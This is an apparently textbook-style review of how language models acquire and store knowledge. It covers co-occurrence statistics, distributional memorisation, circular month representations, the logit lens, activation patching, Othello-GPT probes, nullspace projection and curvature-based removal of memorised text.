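A probe can read latitude from a model's activations, but it can't show how the information got there. One possible source is word statistics. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so how often two place names occur near each other roughly indicates how close the places are. These statistics can also cause errors. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the reason may be that "Sydney" occurs near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. A continuation test wouldn't detect this, because the model hasn't copied a passage.

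Word frequency only partly explains which words models favour. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. Most categories had a clear favourite, and "oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees. The favourite was the answer used most often in English in only 14 categories, whereas a simple preference for common words would make this true of most. For example, "carrot" made up 92 per cent of the vegetables and "potato" only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is the more common word. Frequency did have some effect, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category (average rank correlation 0.30). The test used the frequencies of single words, so it does not rule out co-occurrence as an explanation. "Carrot" may well occur near "vegetable" more often than "potato" does.

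### Distributional memorisation

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow co-occurrence counts. They defined distributional memorisation as the rank correlation between the probabilities a model gives to correct answers and the probabilities calculated from counts in its training corpus. The infini-gram rule can provide the corpus probabilities, but it uses only the few words just before the next token. The evidence for an answer may be several paragraphs away, so the researchers also counted pairs of phrases.

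1. They take n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, from the questions and answers of a task.
2. They pair each question n-gram with the answer n-grams that are close to it in meaning, as judged by a separate model that turns text into vectors. For a translation task, this produces pairs such as a French phrase and its English equivalent.
3. They count how often both members of a pair occur in the same document and divide by the count of the question n-gram:

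$$P_{\text{corpus}}(a \mid q) = \frac{\text{count}(q \text{ and } a \text{ in one document})}{\text{count}(q)}$$

4. They rank all the pairs by this probability, rank them again by the model's probability for the answer n-gram, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose three pairs have corpus probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, and the model gives their answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The values differ, but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1.

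The main experiments used Pythia models of different sizes and their training corpus, the Pile. The researchers first checked that the Pile contained no long runs of text from the test sets, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the results.

| Task | Correlation with paired counts | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Falls |
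| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Weaker overall | Falls |
| Translation into English and other languages (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

The translation result depends on what we correlate with the counts. Across six European languages, the larger models translated better when the Pile had more phrase pairs for the language, but their probabilities for individual phrases didn't follow the counts. A model may need a lot of French text to learn to translate French, even if it doesn't reproduce how often particular phrases occur together. The mathematics result is less informative because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems.

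Wang and colleagues treat a lower correlation as more generalisation, which is questionable because unreliable counts for rare facts also lower the correlation. A high correlation is ambiguous too, because obscure facts are both rare in the corpus and hard for a model to learn. Even a model that understood all of its training text would be more confident about the facts that appeared there more often. The correlation measures how closely a model's confidence follows the counts, but it doesn't identify the process that produces the answer.

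### From correlation to cause

Wang and colleagues also looked for causal evidence. At several points in training, they estimated whether a training step on a given document would make the correct answer more probable. Documents with both members of a pair had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. In the largest model, the influence was greatest for trivia questions, which agrees with the correlations. But the estimates used 50 documents per question, and the researchers didn't retrain a model without those documents.

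In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for a task so that the wording was either more or less common in the training corpus. Common wording raised accuracy on trivia questions in all five models tested, by between 0.3 and 19 percentage points. Rarer wording helped with mathematics, but by 1.6 points at most. Each task had only one common and one rare version of the instructions, so some other difference between the two could have caused the changes in accuracy.

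In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in test questions with synonyms that were mostly rarer in the training data. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. OLMo and Pythia models lost between 16 and 27.5 per cent of their accuracy on three tasks that test common sense or story comprehension. The models lost less on grammar tasks, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject.

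The synonyms caused the drop, but the experiment doesn't show that their frequency did. A synonym from a dictionary can have the right meaning and still sound odd in its sentence. Llama 3.1 8B classified about 95 per cent of a sample of the altered sentences as keeping their meaning, but their wording could still be odd. Replacing words with more common synonyms would be a useful control. If frequency were the cause, these changes should do much less harm, or even help.

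The influence of short phrases also seems to level off during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) calculated distributional memorisation with the infini-gram rule at successive points in Pythia's training. It rose to a peak, then stayed level or fell slightly, while accuracy on trivia questions kept improving. About 72 per cent of the matching contexts were four tokens or shorter, so short phrases can't account for the later improvement. Co-occurrence over longer distances could still account for it, because the paired counts in the earlier study followed the models' answers to trivia questions more closely than the infini-gram probabilities did.

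### How month names form a circle

In many models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues derive this circle from co-occurrence counts. They begin with a matrix that has one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. The entry for words *i* and *j* is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. An entry of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a positive entry means they occur together more often.

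Word2vec, an older method, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Earlier work had shown that such methods approximately learn the main eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the matrix multiplies every number in the list by the same constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and the larger its eigenvalue, the more the words spread out along that coordinate.

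The main assumption is that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. January and March should then have the same entry in the co-occurrence matrix as June and August, which is approximately true in Wikipedia. Shifting every month forward by one leaves such a matrix unchanged, and the eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves.

For example, suppose each season word occurs near another copy of itself three times as often as chance predicts, near the neighbouring seasons 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season exactly as often as chance predicts. The formula converts these ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1 into 1, 0.4 and 0.

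| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

A cosine wave sampled at the four seasons is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 1. The spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the summer row gives −1 and the autumn row gives 0. Together, these results are the original list, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.

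With the cosine as the first coordinate and the sine as the second, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons go round a circle in the right order, although the matrix contains only co-occurrence values. Of the matrix's two other eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The other, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.2, so it moves winter and summer slightly up and spring and autumn slightly down.

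With twelve months, the first two coordinates are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees times the month's number, which places the months on a circle. These two coordinates are the slowest waves, and they have the largest eigenvalues because months that are close together co-occur more often. The circle is therefore the most visible shape, and faster waves bend it into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this arrangement in word vectors they calculated from Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

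### Years and places

Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle. The Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow such a curve closely, except for kinks around the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that how often those years appear together no longer depends only on the time between them. A purely numerical representation of years would not explain these kinks, so such irregularities are useful evidence that a pattern comes from word statistics.

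For places, distance on a map replaces time between months. The researchers assumed that US states co-occur less often the farther apart they are, calculated the resulting eigenvectors and compared them with those of real models. The main patterns varied slowly across the country, as they did in the word vectors and in Gemma's activations. This comparison is looser than the one for months because the states are not evenly spaced and the researchers chose the rate of decline by eye.

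A linear probe can approximate latitude or longitude by adding up slow waves, and each faster wave makes the result more precise. In the theory, halving the squared error takes twice as many waves for years and four times as many for places. This approximation explains why linear probes for location also work on simple word vectors. Their success on large models is weak evidence that the models have learned any geography beyond what the word counts contain.

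Holding out whole countries doesn't rule out this explanation either. If co-occurrence depends on distance everywhere, the counts alone produce axes that all countries share.

Gemma's activations also contained patterns that came from its tokeniser. The tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors. Among the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers left this pattern out of their maps. Word statistics and tokenisation can both affect the same vectors, and a plot that shows only some of the coordinates may hide the effect of one.

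### Removing the obvious evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, such as "open from April to September", by setting every entry for a pair of months in the Wikipedia matrix to 0, the value for chance co-occurrence. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the matrix and didn't retrain a language model. Deleting those sentences would also have removed the other words in them.

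After the researchers changed 144 of the 625 million entries in the co-occurrence matrix, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes because it is also a verb.) The evidence for the order came from thousands of unchanged entries that link months to other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach".

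The result also depends on compression. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, but each vector in the test had only 1,000 numbers, enough to capture the strongest patterns in the matrix but not every entry. The time of year is one of those patterns because it affects so many words. With 25,000 numbers each, the vectors could have reproduced every entry, including the zeros for the months, and the circle would have disappeared.

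The researchers also tested a small matrix with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The entries between months were again 0, and the months still came out in the right order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order, so the extra words have to carry information about the season.

Retraining tests have the same problem. A probe might still find a map in a model trained without any coordinate tables or any sentence that names two cities, because neighbouring places are often mentioned with the same foods, languages, rivers and football clubs. Removing all of those mentions too would leave very little normal text.

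It is less certain how far the theory applies to large models. Word2vec-type vectors depend only on co-occurrence, so changing the counts directly tests whether co-occurrence causes the pattern. For Gemma, the evidence is only that its activations have a similar shape. Gemma can also adjust a word's vector to fit the context, which is impossible with fixed word vectors. The vector for "May" is out of place throughout the network when the prompt is just "May", but when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers.

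The theory also doesn't fully explain the land-and-water map, because it shows how the names of places could form a map, while henry's prompts contain only coordinates. The model would still have to connect a number such as 34° N with a position on that map and then determine whether the point is on land.

### How often a fact must occur

Frequency may also affect the form in which a model stores facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Let *s* be the model's vector for the subject, "Miles Davis", at a middle layer, and *o* the final vector from which it predicts the object, "trumpet". The relation is linear if the same matrix *W* and vector *b* work for all musicians:

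$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation. They tested the formula by using it to edit a subject's vector, for example so that the model would answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The score, called causality, is the share of edits that produced the intended answer.

They then counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in the training data. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together more often than a certain threshold.

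| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how often a model must see one particular fact. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to establish that size is the reason.

In an OLMo checkpoint after 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the way through training, relations with enough co-occurrences already had high scores. This rules out the explanation that relations become linear simply because the model improves with training. Common relations may still differ from rare ones in some way other than frequency. For example, a country has only one largest city, while a company can have many products. Researchers could separate frequency from the type of relation by inserting invented facts into training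 data a randomly chosen number of times, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies in the Hubble models.

Models can also answer correctly about facts that they don't represent linearly. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given five examples, but the causality score was 44 per cent.

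Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting word counts from the representations. They trained a statistical model on OLMo 7B, using the causality score, similar measures of linearity and the probability of the correct answer. They then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus. The statistical model's estimate of how often the object occurred was within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time. Without the measures of linearity, the figure was 42 per cent, and always guessing the average gave 31 per cent.

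The method was less successful in the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, where it scored 49 per cent and guessing the average scored 41 per cent. Single estimates can be very wrong. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. For models such as Qwen, which have public weights but a secret corpus, the method could at best give a rough idea of how common a subject was in the training data.

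### Words that models overuse

Text outside the training corpus also shapes a model. Developers first train a base model on the corpus, which is called pre-training. They then tune it, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training, which teaches it to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. A pattern learned during tuning may have no counterpart in the corpus. The overuse of words such as "delve" is a good test case because researchers have compared the corpus, the base model and the tuned model.

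In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They then compared the model's word use with that of text that was probably similar to its training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | arXiv abstracts | Mostly news | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
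|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-3.5 used "delves" 57 times as often as the arXiv abstracts, which had the highest rate of the sources compared, so no mixture of those sources could explain GPT-3.5's rate. The evidence is weaker for some of the other words on the list of 21. "Boasts" was more common in the news texts than in GPT-3.5's output, and "surpasses" was more common in the arXiv abstracts. GPT-4o mini used "delves" an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 did, but used "underscores" 17 times as often.

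One popular theory is that "delve" is common in the English of countries where many raters live, such as Nigeria. The researchers found no sign of this in a collection of samples of regional varieties of English. But most of the samples have only about a million words, too few to measure a word that may occur less than once per million.

The second comparison is between a base model and its tuned version. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had both versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from the first half of each. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words and the base version 4.3 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 51.4 and 0.6. The base version's rate for "nuanced" corresponds to only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the reported increase of more than 8,000 per cent is very imprecise.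 The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves.

Most of this overuse therefore seems to come from tuning. The comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible, because the two versions differ in fine-tuning, preference training and safety training. Juzek and Ward suspected preference training and tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where companies often hire raters, to compare 30 pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the overused words they contained. The participants who weren't excluded for carelessness chose the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

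The researchers report this small preference as highly significant. However, their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20. Their second analysis allows for this and also gives an estimate of 52.4 per cent, but the reported test compares this with zero instead of 50 per cent. The standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference. An earlier experiment of theirs was also inconclusive, and its participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Preference training remains a plausible cause, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

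Public checkpoints from each training stage allow a more direct test. When Parikh asked the 105 models to "pick a word", 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity", a rare word in ordinary text. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this pattern came from supervised fine-tuning. The base version never gave the answer in 199 valid attempts, but the fine-tuned version gave it 14 per cent of the time. The figure then fell to 7 per cent after preference training and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

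Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contained "serendipity". In some of them, a simulated tool returned random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Those examples may be the source of the answer, but only retraining without them could confirm it. Two smaller series of models did not give the answer at any stage, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

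Fine-tuning can also strengthen an existing preference. For each of the 96 categories, Parikh checked how base models ranked the most popular answers. The models ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise this share, but it made the favourites more probable in the largest OLMo model. A base model may therefore have a preference that rarely shows in its sampled text, so comparing probabilities as well as outputs can help reveal it.

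Results from open models may not apply to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports that commercial models used a "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 times in human writing. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints, including versions from after fine-tuning and preference training, used it less than 0.5 times. Comparing the training stages of these open models would therefore reveal little about the commercial models' overuse.

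## Intervening on activations and weights

Comparing training stages can show when a model acquired a pattern, such as answering "serendipity", but not which internal computations produce the answer. To find those computations, researchers change the model's activations or weights and check whether the answer changes. They can first use the logit lens to get an idea of where to intervene, which is quick because it needs no trained probe.

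### The logit lens

A transformer normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did the same with vectors from the earlier layers of GPT-2. For the residual stream *h* after layer ℓ, the lens computes

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

where LN is the model's own final rescaling step and *W*ᵤ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped after that layer.

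*Reason to Rote* used the lens on a four-layer model trained to add four-digit numbers. The researchers gave 5 per cent of the training sums random wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485, and the model memorised them. On these sums, one layer before the end, the lens gave the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised digit about 10 per cent of the time. At the last layer, it gave the correct digit about 0 per cent of the time and the memorised digit about 100 per cent. So in many cases the model seems to have worked out the correct digit and then replaced it. A trained probe would have been less convincing, because it could have learned to add the leading digits itself.

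The lens assumes that early layers encode tokens in the same way as the last layer, which may be false. So a meaningless list of tokens at layer 5 is weak evidence that the layer contains nothing relevant. Lombardo and colleagues avoided this assumption by fitting a separate linear map at each layer, but a fitted map is a kind of probe and needs the same controls as other probes.

Lens results can also look better than they are. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tests a newer variant from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, and warns that a lens can score well by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. At one point the Jacobian lens beat the lens it was compared with at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all the prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler. Running any lens on unrelated prompts would expose this problem, because filler tokens would rank highest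 there too. The failed replication may be specific to GPT-2, since *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse emoji. When people asked chatbots for one in 2025, many models said it existed, produced a fish or some other animal, and then corrected themselves repeatedly. In October 2025 the AI researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to look for the cause and published an explanation on vgel.me, with examples from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

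The lens suggests that the model builds a vector combining "seahorse" with "emoji". Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes an explanation of the resulting error, credited to Brian Huang. The unembedding compares the final vector with the vector of every token. The vector for "fish plus emoji" is close to that of a real token, but there is no seahorse emoji token, so the model outputs the nearest match, which may be a fish. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the input, and the model's next attempt fails for the same reason.

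That explains why the model outputs the wrong emoji, but not why it acts as if a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two guesses from Vogel. Many people falsely remember a seahorse emoji, and models may have learned this from their writing. Or both people and models may infer it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. The lens can't distinguish these guesses, because either would lead to the same vector. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) complicates the first guess by reporting the discovery of an older seahorse emoji that did exist. A corpus search could count the mentions of a seahorse emoji in an open model's training data, and retraining without those texts would show whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

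The lens only reads activations, so it also cannot show whether the combined vector causes the wrong emoji. A researcher could test that by replacing the "seahorse" part with "fish" and checking whether the model then produces the fish emoji and stops.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers "Land" for 10° N, 20° E, which is in Chad, and "Water" for 10° N, 40° W, which is in the Atlantic. A researcher runs the Atlantic prompt again, but at one layer replaces the vector at the end of the longitude with the one from the Chad run. The remaining layers then run normally. The usual score is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

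$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Atlantic}}{\text{Chad} - \text{Atlantic}}$$

Suppose the score for "Land" minus the score for "Water" is 4 for Chad and −4 for the Atlantic, and the patch raises the Atlantic result to 2. The patch has recovered 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the difference, so the copied vector is enough to change the answer. But the vector contains everything the model stored at that position, including the digits themselves, so the result wouldn't show that the model had worked out a location on a map.

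Ablation removes something instead. Researchers may set a component's output to zero, replace it with an average, or delete one direction from the residual stream. If *ŵ* is a direction of length 1, the last of these is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

A drop in accuracy after an ablation shows that the change disrupted the model. It doesn't show that the model needed the information the researcher meant to remove, because later layers may work badly with vectors unlike those in training. Removing a random component of the same size is a useful control. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because another part of the model may supply the same information.

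Patching a few chosen directions is more specific than patching a whole vector, but it can mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, as if the researcher had altered the intended feature.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known interventions, on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. The model was trained on lists of moves from millions of random games of Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet nearly all of the model's predicted moves were legal.

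The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but small neural networks were wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of squares. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and let the remaining layers run. The predicted moves changed to match the new board. On average the model made about 0.1 errors in its set of legal moves with the edit, compared with about 2.7 without it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so recall of stored games can't explain the result.

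*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so its representation of "black" flips every turn. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, linear probes were very accurate, and adding a single vector was enough to change the model's representation of a square.

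A later objection is that the model may have no general procedure for updating the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 blog post, describes neurons that seem to follow narrow local rules, such as changing three particular squares when a certain move follows a certain arrangement of discs. Many such rules could keep a board mostly correct without anything like the game's general rule.

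Two tests of what Othello models learn give mixed results. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* checked whether the models treat two games alike when they lead to the same board. A model trained on random games did much better than one trained on championship games, probably because random play covers far more positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an Othello model further to write out the board. The boards it wrote often contained errors but still allowed the right next moves, which suggests that the model mainly tracks what it needs to predict a legal move.

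Neither result undermines the evidence from the edits, because a set of local rules can read and write a representation of the board, and later layers responded to changes in it. The objection applies to the separate claim that the model understands the game as a whole. For the land-and-water map, the equivalent experiment would shift the encoded longitude by 20 degrees and check whether the coastlines also shift by 20 degrees. If they did, the model would be using the encoded longitude to answer, even if it had learned the coastlines as thousands of local rules.

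### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many studies test whether a model uses a property by deleting the direction that a probe found for it. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the model needs the property, and if accuracy doesn't fall, that the model doesn't use it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still present after the deletion.

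Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value *y* in two coordinates, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors can read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy drops only if its later layers use the first coordinate. Since *y* is still available either way, the experiment tests only whether the model relies on the deleted copy.

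Jiang trained small models, some of them transformers and others older or newer designs without attention, on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far, how deeply its brackets nest, and the combined result of a series of reorderings. When Jiang deleted the direction each probe used, new probes matched the original accuracy in almost every case. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet the new probe still scored 100 per cent.

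Iterative nullspace projection is a better test than deleting a single probe's direction. Researchers train a probe, delete its direction, train another on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then delete all the directions at once while the model runs, and compare the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, deleting one direction was too little to show that the model used the property. It lowered accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 per cent, which many researchers would read as proof that the model ignored the property. Deleting the full set of directions removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance for nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4 per cent.

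The longer procedure also has limits. These small models have only 128 directions per layer, and on the bracket task the procedure reached its cap of 100 deletions with the probes still above chance. Deleting 100 random directions cut the transformer's accuracy by 59 per cent, so a fair comparison has to use fewer. With 32 deletions, removing the probe directions cut accuracy by 83 per cent, and removing random ones cut it by 4 per cent. In larger models already trained on ordinary text, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probes down to chance. A property may also survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. In one run on the odd-or-even task, 23 deletions brought the probes down to chance without harming the model.

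Even a complete deletion shows only that the model needs those directions, which may also carry other information. Jiang also found that a probe works best at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction does the most damage. In Pythia 160M, trained on the bracket task, the probe worked best at layer 11, while deletion did the most damage at layer 7. Choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy alone can therefore miss the layers where intervening has the most effect.

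### Memorised errors that depend on the general rule

Interventions can also test whether memorisation and general rules use separate parts of a model. *Reason to Rote* found that the components behind the general rule appeared to be a subset of those behind the memorised errors. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because one component can do two unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore also disrupted the rule to see what happened to the errors.

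The researchers used two-step questions, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the correct answer, the model must first identify the mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. Where the training data gave a random wrong answer, the model could in principle have memorised it without identifying Drew. The researchers used iterative nullspace projection to remove Drew from the activations. The correct answers lost the most probability, but the memorised wrong answers also became much less likely, especially after removal at layer 2.

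The control deleted only one random direction, while the procedure ran for up to three rounds. This small mismatch is unlikely to explain the result, because random deletions usually had little effect in Jiang's experiments.

The addition model shows that a model can memorise errors while keeping the rule it has learned. By training step 4,000, it gave correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. One neuron was normally active when the total lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028 = 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model give the memorised answer, 6108. The neuron's behaviour on other sums remained broadly the same.

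Patching confirmed that such small changes mattered. When the researchers copied in activations from before memorisation, the model stopped making most of its memorised errors and still solved new sums. The models were very small, and each error contradicted a rule the model had already learned. A model may store text that contradicts no such rule, such as a paragraph of a novel, differently.

### Removing low-curvature directions

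If memorised items are small adjustments to shared mechanisms, it might be possible to remove many at once without listing them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The loss measures the prediction error that training reduces, and its curvature in a given direction is how sharply it bends upwards as the weights move that way.

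For a single memorised text, some weight directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them destroys the exact wording. Averaged over many texts, however, these directions have lower curvature than directions that matter for many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

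Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back (how the loss changes with each output) over about 20 million tokens. They then found the main directions *v*ⱼ of the activations, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions *u*ᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ. Together these split the matrix into components:

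$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, as many as it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. If the gradient strengths are 4 and 1 and the activation strengths are 3 and 1, multiplying each pair gives four components with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A threshold of 60 per cent keeps only the first, since 12 is 60 per cent of 20. The researchers used this threshold on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

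The curvature edit reduced the share of a set of memorised 48-token endings that the model reproduced from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For the last eight tokens of famous quotations, the share fell to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, which trains on examples of the text to remove, did about as well on web text similar to its examples, but the model still reproduced 60 per cent of the quotations. The curvature edit doesn't need such examples to delete text, although the researchers used some to choose the layers.

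The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely, as the table shows.

| Type of task | Accuracy kept after the edit (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
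| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Some of these differences may come from the scoring. On a task with two possible answers, a model that has lost all its ability still gets about half of them right by guessing, but guessing almost never produces a 48-token passage. Scoring can't explain every gap, though. On one multiple-choice exam, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent while the computer science score hardly changed. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

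The edit that impairs recitation also impairs arithmetic, but this doesn't establish that the model had stored the answers to sums. The results rank types of task by how much they depend on directions that few texts use. A stored answer would depend on such directions, but so could an exact method of calculation that the model needs only for text containing numbers. Merullo and colleagues say that the directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure". The scores are also averages over many questions, so they can't show how the model produces any one answer.

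Facts vary in the same way. The edited model kept nearly all its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78 per cent on company chief executives. This fits the earlier finding that models represent frequent relations in a simpler, linear form.

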